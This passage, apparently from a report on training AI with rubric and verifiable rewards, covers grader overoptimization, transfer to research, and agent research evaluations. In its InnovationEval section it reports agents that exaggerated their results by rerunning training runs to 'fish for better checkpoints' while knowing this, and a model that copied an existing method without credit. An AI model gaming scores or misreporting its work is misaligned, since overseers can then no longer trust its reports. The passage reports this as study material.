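The researchers also found two remedies. On eight of the worst tasks, they first had the model imitate 64 worked examples from a stronger model, and sufficiency ended at about 0.65 instead of falling below 0.1. The second remedy was to add either measure to the reward, which also improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. The failure came from a reward that ignored reasoning, and a better reward largely corrected it. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026),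 describes a similar correction in mathematics, where rubrics penalize unsound steps that a comparison of answers would miss.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

A grader may also be accurate at the start of training and become less so as the model changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in chatbots trained on human preferences, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid collecting a huge number of human ratings, they used one reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate its ratings, optimized a language model against these imitations, and tracked the scores from both the imitations and the gold standard.

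The imitation's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the early gains grew with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, measured by how far its output probabilities had shifted. Doubling the gain therefore meant moving the model about four times as far, and beyond some point moving it further made the answers worse. Penalizing the model for this movement did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Larger language models did better overall, but the gap between the two scores was about as wide as for smaller models.

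Four years later, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar divergence in a method that companies now use for open-ended work (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and scientific questions, and another language model graded each answer against a rubric. The grader was the weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies also graded the answers against the same rubrics, but the training did not use their grades.

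Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader since the previous check that all three outside graders rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the outside graders' score levelled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same pattern under the weak grader, so a more capable model did not solve the problem.

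A company can stop training when quality stops improving, and the researchers found a warning sign in the model's own output probabilities that needs no outside grader. But stopping early gives up whatever the model could still have learned. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 rounds and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. In this experiment, the quality of the grader determined how far training could go. The researchers ran each set-up only once, and their outside graders were also models, although these agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

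### How a rubric becomes a reward

The main reply to this view is that language models can grade work that programs cannot, if they have good enough rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out how this works. Each criterion in a task's rubric has a weight, and a model decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

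r = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. An ordinary verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake at 0.9.

Suppose a model has to plan an experiment to test whether a drug slows tumour growth by blocking a certain protein. A rubric with these weights might score two plans as follows.

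| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares treated cells with untreated ones | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the test in cells that lack the protein | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Uses tumour cells from several patients | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Includes a timetable | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids claiming that results in cells prove a benefit to patients | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **3.9** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** |

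The second criterion tests the hypothesis. If the drug slows growth even in cells without the protein, it must be working in some other way. Plan A would leave that question open, but it makes up the missing point by including more patients and a timetable, so the two plans get the same score. If they were the only two attempts in a group, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

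To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which made 16 attempts at each question. The model did best when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the criteria's weights. This raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond, in relative terms, compared with training on ratings given without a rubric or a reference answer. The gain was much smaller compared with using a grader that had the reference answer but no rubric.

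Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o-mini decided whether the answers met them. The same model had also graded the training. Mahmoud and colleagues later compared its verdicts with those of their three outside graders and found that it wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading mistakes. The gain on GPQA Diamond is more secure because that test has known answers.

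### What rubrics leave out

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with their stronger grader to those of the untrained model. The three outside graders favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

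About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead. This weighting would be a serious weakness in research, where one hidden flaw can make a long, thorough study worthless.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score for covering each question's detailed criteria, the kind of score it was trained to raise, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My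 baby has a fever", the trained model gave an answer of almost 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. As in the example of the two plans, the sum lets minor points make up for a missed decision. Even before training, deleting the key advice from the model's answers lowered the reward by less than one point, about as much as rewording the answers changed it.

To fix this, the researchers sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the research-plan example, grouping the two essential criteria would leave Plan B at 0.74 but cut Plan A to 1.9 / 3.9, or about 0.49. In the medical experiment, grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria, which a model again applied, from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage. That recovered a little over a third of the loss.

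The damage depends on the kind of work. Two outside graders who saw no rubric almost always favoured the rubric-trained model in creative and other writing, and favoured it more than half the time in dialogue. In science the two graders disagreed sharply. Other fixes are at an early stage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random at each step so that the model does not keep training against the same list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins.

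### Training models to plan research

The best evidence for rubrics in research comes from an experiment in which people judged the results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 papers from leading machine-learning conferences, along with ten features that a good plan for reaching that goal should have. A model with 30 billion weights then learned to write plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The copy could see the rubric, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The researchers penalized plans over 750 words because early versions had become very long.

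Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the two models' plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to produce good results, but rated the original model's plans more feasible in 64% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 56%. They also judged 84% of the automatically extracted criteria necessary for a good plan, so the extraction had worked fairly well.

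This shows that rubrics can improve work that no program can check, but also that they have the limit sceptics predict. After about 120 rounds, the training score kept rising but a stronger model's scores began to diverge from it, so the researchers chose the version from round 100. They could see the problem only because they had a stronger grader. As Goel and colleagues point out, a company training the most capable model has no stronger model to grade its work and would need human experts. Experts are slow and expensive, and models are a poor substitute on individual cases. A panel of leading models agreed with the experts only weakly, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

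For research goals from medical papers and recent preprints, Goel and colleagues used only model graders to measure relative gains of 12% to 22%. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts judged them without seeing results, and good researchers are often wrong about which experiments will succeed.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) converted 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics into more tasks of this kind, with rubrics meant to be harder to satisfy by restating the question. Each question comes only from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer comes only from its methods and experimental design. A model then writes ten criteria for each question. By another model's count, 3.7% of these criteria could be inferred from the question, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in other collections. Some of the overlap in those collections is deliberate,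 since some of Goel and colleagues' criteria check that a plan respects the constraints stated in the question.

Wang and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, a copy of the model that could see the rubric guided the model in training, token by token. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 70% on the share of specific criteria met and 30% on the share of general ones. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 5.6, 5.0 and 4.8 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, compared with 0.3, 2.0 and 2.1 points from reinforcement learning alone. Language models did all the scoring, and the one that scored the benchmarks had also written the PaperGym criteria. The results show that the models learned to write plans that this grader scores higher, but not that a scientist would find the plans better.

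Both projects depend on finished papers. Their rubrics reflect what the original researchers did, so an equally good plan that took a different route could lose points. The grader for an open problem would have no such paper to draw on. Three of the experiments give some idea of how much is lost without one.

- Gunjal and colleagues also trained on HealthBench questions. The score was 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not, compared with 23.9% for ratings without a rubric or a reference.
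- Goel and colleagues removed the goal-specific criteria from the training of a smaller model and kept the general guidelines. The model then made about half the improvement.
- Wang and colleagues tried criteria written from the question alone in the first stage of their training. These kept about 70% of the gain on a test of proposed methods and almost 90% on a test of experimental design.

All three suggest that a model can learn something useful from a grader that doesn't have the answer, which is encouraging for research. But all these scores came from model graders, and the underlying problems had all been solved. A model that writes criteria for a question may already have a rough idea of how people answer it from its training. For an unsolved problem, perhaps nobody knows what a good plan would have to include.

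The largest claims for rubrics come from companies that train models for office work. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) is a model for finance, law, consulting and operations, trained entirely on synthetic tasks and rubrics. The company reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks over GLM-5.3 Flash, the open model it started from, with 6.5% fewer tokens. It also says the model comes within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the company's internal tests and costs $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. These are a vendor's figures, and the company reports the gains as benchmark scores, not as experts' opinions of the finished work.

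Paper Instruments also explains how its criteria are written. In one task, the model has to write a memo telling a company's board which financial forecast to approve and what the company's lawyers still have to clear. A criterion based on an exact phrase and a fixed order would reject two of three good answers. A criterion that required only a useful update would accept all three, but also three incomplete answers. The right criterion is whether the memo separates what the board can approve now from what still needs clearance. The criterion's author can draw that line because the facts of the case are settled. In research, the facts that would separate a good answer from a bad one are often what researchers are trying to discover.

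One way around this is to grade the parts of a project that can be checked. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, argues that more work is verifiable than it might seem, once its necessary components are counted. A program can check whether an analysis runs, whether the statistics are right and whether the cited papers exist. But a study can pass all these checks and still address the wrong question, much as Plan A did. Amodei's confidence rests instead on generalization. When Patel suggested that the emphasis on verification showed a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalize, Amodei replied that Anthropic was already seeing training on verifiable tasks lead to substantial improvement on tasks that can't be verified.

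## The case that training on ordinary checkable tasks is enough

If skills carry over in the way Amodei described, nobody needs an environment for every open problem. A company could train a model on mathematics, code and office work, where grading is easy and reliable, and then ask it to do research. On this view, much of research depends on general skills, such as keeping a long argument consistent, noticing a mistake, remembering a useful result from another field and giving up on an approach that isn't working. Checkable tasks exercise these skills too. If reinforcement learning strengthens the skills themselves, and not just habits suited to one kind of task, the model will still have them when it works on problems that no grader could score.

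Proponents of this view claim that practice on solved problems helps a model with unsolved problems in the same field, as it does for students. They also make the more ambitious claim that practice in mathematics and programming helps with cancer biology. Fields where checking is slow and expensive can do without their own environments only if this second claim is true, but the best evidence comes from mathematics and mostly supports the first.

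### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by counting a longer distance. In a grid of whole-number points, two points are √65 apart if one lies 1 step across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the axes and reversing directions brings the total to 16 such moves, so a large grid of n points has about 8n pairs at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime, 17, doubles the count to about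 16n, though the grid must be larger before edge effects become negligible. Continuing this way gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant.

As n grows, log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was much higher, at a constant times n^(4/3).

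In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an internal model had found better arrangements. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. This refutes the conjecture however small δ is, because the conjecture requires the exponent to approach 1 as n grows. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ = 0.014 works.

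The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, whose elements need more and more coordinates. If a system of size f yields n ≈ A^f points, each at unit distance from about B^f others, the number of unit-distance pairs is roughly n^(1 + log B / log A), and this exponent does not shrink as f grows. The difficulty is finding systems for which B stays above 1, but number theorists had known how to build suitable ones since the 1960s.

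OpenAI says the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, given software for searching through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. It had run the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. OpenAI also argues, more ambitiously, that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge would be useful in biology and medicine.

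### How new the ideas were

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They trace most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. One of the main counting arguments resembles one that number theorists had used for a different purpose, and coding theorists had long used the kind of infinite sequence of number systems that appears in the proof. The new step was to let the size of the number system grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

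The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another single system of the right type. Sawin explains that any such system gives Erdős's bound again, so there seems to be no reason to try a whole sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to disprove the conjecture with systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

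The nine differ on how much originality the proof required. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have ingenious ideas of their own and carry them through. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could search through all 2^k k-bit sequences. Gowers suspects the hints for this proof would be fairly short. They might begin with suggestions to look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing size. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's solution, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them and ask.

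Thomas Bloom explains that people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about an advanced part of number theory to finish the argument. Few people met all four conditions. In his view, the model met them through patience and an enormous range of technical knowledge.

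This fits the transfer argument well, because pretraining could supply the wide knowledge and practice on hard problems of almost any kind could supply the persistence. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required a major new idea. But Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain by knowledge and persistence alone, and AI proofs later in 2026 confirmed this.

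### What the disproof leaves open

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is strong evidence against the idea that every open problem needs its own environment. Judging by OpenAI's account, nobody had to write a series of easier tasks leading up to the conjecture or decide how much to reward partial progress on it.

The unit distance result is much weaker evidence that skills carry over from one field to another, because OpenAI has not published the model's training mix. A "general-purpose" model was not built only for mathematics, but it may still have practised on a huge number of mathematical problems, including proofs. This is quite likely, since a researcher told Barber and Denain that mathematics and code still have the most plentiful environments. If the model trained on thousands of proofs in number theory and geometry, the unit distance problem was a harder example of something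 it had already practised.

The announced success also came from a larger set of attempts. OpenAI does not say how many other Erdős problems were in the collection or how many the model solved. Wood points out that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. One success shows that a model can solve an open problem, but a success rate would be more useful for deciding whether to invest in new environments.

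Transfer may also work unusually well in mathematics. The ingredients of this proof were already in the literature, and the model could check each step by reasoning. But a model trying to find out why a tumour resists a drug may need a measurement that no one has yet made, and better reasoning cannot replace it.

### Measuring transfer directly

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model. One copy's training would include tasks from the field of interest, say biology. The other copy would get the same number of tasks and the same amount of computing, but with tasks from other fields in place of the biology. Both would then try biology problems that neither had seen. The share of the benefit that carries over is

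transfer = (S_without − S_start) / (S_with − S_start)

where S_start is the score before reinforcement learning, S_without is the score after training without biology tasks, and S_with is the score after training with them. If the scores were 20%, 26% and 40%, transfer would be 6/20, or 0.3. A value near 1 would mean that biology environments add almost nothing, and a value near 0 that the model learns little biology without them. For questions about research, the test would have to consist of research problems, with experts grading the results without knowing which copy produced them.

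No leading company appears to have published this comparison for its best model. The nearest published experiments use small models and puzzles. When Zeng and colleagues trained models in more of their *RLVE* environments, the models did better on 50 environments left out of training, so they were learning something more general than how to do each puzzle. Training in a single environment also gave better results on those 50 when the problems got harder as the model improved than when the difficulty stayed fixed.

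The test is limited because the team chose the 50 environments at random from a collection it had written itself, so many of them probably resembled the training environments closely. Leaving every mathematical environment, or every logic puzzle, out of training would be a harder test and closer to the question of whether such training carries over to research.

Zeng and colleagues also compared their environments with DeepMath-103K, a mathematical reasoning dataset that took about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to build. With the same starting model and training set-up, training on the puzzle environments raised the average score across six tests by about 2 points more than training on DeepMath-103K did. This favours the transfer view, because none of the environments used data designed for the tests. But the tests cover coding and logic as well as mathematics,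 which put a purely mathematical dataset at a disadvantage, and some of the 400 environments are themselves mathematical.

Lu and colleagues also compared the same environments with Golden Goose, their set of questions made from textbooks and other texts. This comparison comes closer to leaving a whole field out of training. Science scores rose by 0.62 points without Golden Goose and 3.48 points with it. Treating these as the gains from training without and with science gives a transfer of about 0.18. The figure is very rough because it rests on one short test in Golden Goose's own multiple-choice format, but it suggests that a model can become better at reasoning without gaining much in a field that depends on knowledge.

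People who make environments have a similar impression. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not carry over as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble one another and draw on common skills, which makes sense if skills carry over mainly between related kinds of work. The founder sells environments, and so gains if buyers believe that each field needs its own. Buyers seem to believe it, since they spend heavily on office tasks when mathematics problems would be much cheaper. But they may buy office tasks because direct practice is the quickest way to make an office product reliable, even if general training would eventually make it reliable too.

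### Uneven results in AI research

AI research is a good place to look for transfer, because AI companies employ experts in it, can run experiments on their own computers and have a strong reason to automate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. By these estimates, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

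*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering, even though coding has more environments than almost any other field. If missing environments were the main obstacle, we might expect the weakest results in the fields with the fewest tasks to practise on. Practice at fixing bugs in public programs may not carry over to the specialized code that serves a large model, which would mean that transfer is limited even within programming. Alternatively, the serving tasks may just be longer or harder.

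OpenAI's agents improved quickly over the year. Their estimated success rates on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would need, allow a rough check on how much length matters. If a task twice as long were like two of the shorter tasks in a row, the agent would have to succeed at both, and its success rate would be the square of its rate on the shorter task.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
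|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Four to eight hours, if the shorter rate were squared | 5% | 21% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks than this simple calculation predicts. In October, the gap between the two lengths was 11 points, compared with 54 points between monitoring and serving code. The kind of work therefore seems to matter more than a doubling in length, although monitoring tasks may also be shorter on average. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone. Researchers may also delegate a day's work only when they expect the agent to succeed, which could explain the good results on long tasks.

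Somebody had already defined these tasks, whereas Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a whole research project, from idea to result. *Can AI automate AI R&amp;D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version, which asked agents to invent a training technique that beats a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

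Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they think Sol got even this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better, and their own notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, though they can't tell how deliberate it was. If it is a habit from training, it complicates the transfer argument, because a model that practises on scored tasks may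 carry over a tendency to chase the score along with its useful skills. That tendency could do a lot of harm in research, where the score is only a stand-in for a discovery.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, whose authors graded the work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A post about the same experiments, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, contrasts this with the past year's progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect if training on checkable tasks mainly improved the checkable parts of research.

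### Explanations other than missing environments

The failures don't show that the agents needed research environments. The comparison in InnovationEval was demanding, since SDPO worked well enough to publish. Many human projects of the same size would also fail to match it. The unit distance result has the opposite bias, because OpenAI announced a success from a collection of problems. A fair comparison of mathematics with AI research would need the success rate on a fixed list of problems in each.

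Length is another possible cause, because an early mistake in a long project can spoil everything after it. Long tasks of any kind might teach a model to recover from such mistakes. If so, a company could train a model on long software projects and still expect it to get better at research. Feedback also differs between fields. A gap in a mathematical argument stays in the same place until the model finds it, but a training experiment gives slightly different numbers each time, so an agent with a limited budget can easily mistake luck for progress.

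Agents may also lack context. An engineer at OpenAI knows why earlier attempts to speed up the serving code failed, and much of that knowledge may never have been written down. The two unpublished papers likewise came from people who had been working on their questions for much longer than six days. If missing context is the main problem, better notes would help more than new training.

InnovationEval included a partial test of this explanation. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper and also tested newer models that had probably read it during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. None of the models matched the original result, so they had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they did not have to think of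 it. The agents with the unpublished papers, by contrast, completed the engineering but did not answer the question. Part of the difference may be that making an experiment run is easier than reproducing a particular improvement.

Practice on research tasks might correct either weakness. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on complete machine-learning projects and another on equally long software projects, then giving both the same unfamiliar research question. The experiment would take a lot of computing. With InnovationEval's compute budget, 16 attempts at a single task would use 48,000 GPU-hours, more than 40 times what Zeng and colleagues used for their whole run in the 400 puzzle environments.

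## What makes an environment useful when the problem is very hard

All that computing would be wasted if every attempt failed, because the training algorithm learns only from differences in score between attempts. On a very hard problem, the attempts do all fail, so most methods for training on such problems are ways to produce a few successes.

### What developers look for in a task

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking. One researcher warned of coding tasks whose repository still holds later versions of the program, so the model can look up the fix. Several interviewees also wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

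A task that the model passes 70% of the time still provides a training signal. For a pass rate p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and equals 0.21 at both 30% and 70%. Developers presumably drop the 70% task because the model has less left to gain from it. A model can learn even from a task it almost always solves. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model partway through one of its rare failed attempts, aiming for a point from which it recovers about half the time.

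Interviewees also wanted tasks that range in difficulty, for example some with a pass rate of 30%, some at 5% and some at zero. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it should begin to succeed on the ones it used to always fail. This works only if the tasks draw on the same skills, and two experiments with opposite results suggest how closely related the tasks have to be.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. The model never solved networks with ten branches of ten points each, even after training with four different methods, including one that gives credit for intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers. When they added an equal number of networks with five branches of five points to the training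 data, the model learned to solve the hard version with ordinary training. Adding networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. Mixing every size together worked, so a developer with a full range of sizes would not have to guess which one to add.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with mathematics. They collected problems that a model with 4 billion weights had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained it on these and on problems it solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the model improved on them faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate. Adding even easier problems worsened the result further. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems the model can already solve. In a smaller test with one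 hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem held back progress much more than a closely related one. Encouraging more random output didn't help. Rewarding the model for having at least one success in a group of attempts didn't help either, because a group with no successes still earned nothing.

The likely reason for the difference is that a network with ten branches requires the same procedure as one with five, whereas two competition problems may have little in common. A company that wants to build up to an open problem would therefore need easier problems that use the same methods, and a large stock of general mathematics problems might not be enough.

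### How quickly successes disappear

If a model has pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in n separate attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 attempts | In 128 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 92% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 0.013% | About 693,000 |

At a pass rate of about 2%, the interviewees' minimum, a group of 64 attempts usually contains at least one success. But checking for a success in one group is a noisy way to test whether a task meets that minimum. A task with a true pass rate of 2% produces no success in 64 attempts 27% of the time, and a task with a rate of 0.5% produces at least one equally often. The pass rate also depends on how long the model's attempts may be. Qu and colleagues point out that a tight limit can make an easy problem look hard, so they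 allowed up to 32,000 tokens when choosing their problems.

An open problem's pass rate usually starts near the bottom of the table or below it. Nobody knows the rate in advance, and after 128 straight failures it could still be 0.1%, one in a million or zero. If it were one in a million and each attempt took a million tokens, a 50% chance of solving the problem would take about 690 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

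A large collection of problems helps if they are not too hard. With 1,000 problems at a 0.1% pass rate, 64 attempts at each would solve about 62 of them, and training could start from those successes. If the pass rate were one in a million, the same number of attempts would most likely solve none.

### At most one bit per attempt

Even when some attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail score carries very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares it with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from AIGI, an AI governance group at the university. During pretraining, the model predicts each token and then learns what it was. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess much of the text, and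 Ord estimates that each token then supplies about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail, which supplies at most one bit.

It is worth a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the general formula in *bits per sample*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Dividing by the length of the attempt gives the information per token.

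| Pass rate | Bits per result | Bits per token, if an attempt takes a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.00000014 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.000000011 |

At a 50% pass rate, this is about three million times less information per token than the 3 bits of late pretraining. At a 0.1% pass rate, it is more than 250 million times less. A success at the 0.1% rate would provide about 10 bits, but successes are so rare that the average stays low.

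Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a method with a higher limit may not teach more in practice. A grader could also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also worth more than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is nearly always worthless.

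DeepSeek's results suggest that this last point matters a great deal. At one bit each, the scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would total about 0.7 megabytes, while V3's pretraining, at 3 bits per token, would have supplied more than 5 terabytes. Yet those 0.7 megabytes were enough to raise the model's score on the 2024 AIME about fivefold.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an admittedly speculative blog post, suggests that reinforcement learning can work with so few bits because its score concerns only the task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is about the next word and is largely irrelevant to any given task. If the number of bits were what mattered, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should work much better than reinforcement learning, because imitation gives a signal on every token. The post points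 out that the model improves less with imitation.

The same post concedes that reinforcement learning can move a model only a short distance from where it starts, so earlier training has to raise the pass rate first. Patel goes further, arguing that the scores provide valuable information only within a narrow range of pass rates, and that reaching that range is most of the work because each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly as much computing as the one before. By this estimate, going from one in a million to 1% takes four of these steps, and the scores contribute almost nothing until the last one. The reply to Ord is therefore convincing for tasks that a model can already do occasionally, but it helps little with open problems.

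Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth. Reinforcement learning made game-playing programs superhuman at Go, but learning one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. If that pattern holds for language models, companies can expect large gains in the fields they train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. That would be a reason not to rely on gains from other fields carrying over to research.

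### Worked examples that gradually disappear

A language model often does better at a task after reading a few solved examples. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses this to produce early successes.

1. The developers assemble a bank of solved problems of the same kind as the training tasks. For each type of puzzle they used 20, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2.
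2. Before each task, the training software decides at random whether to show the model two examples from the bank. At step t of T, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − (t − 1)/(T − 1)), which falls steadily from 50% to zero.
3. The model makes its attempts, the grader scores only what the model wrote, and the algorithm updates the weights as usual.

By the end of training the model works without examples. Withholding them half the time from the start keeps it from depending on them.

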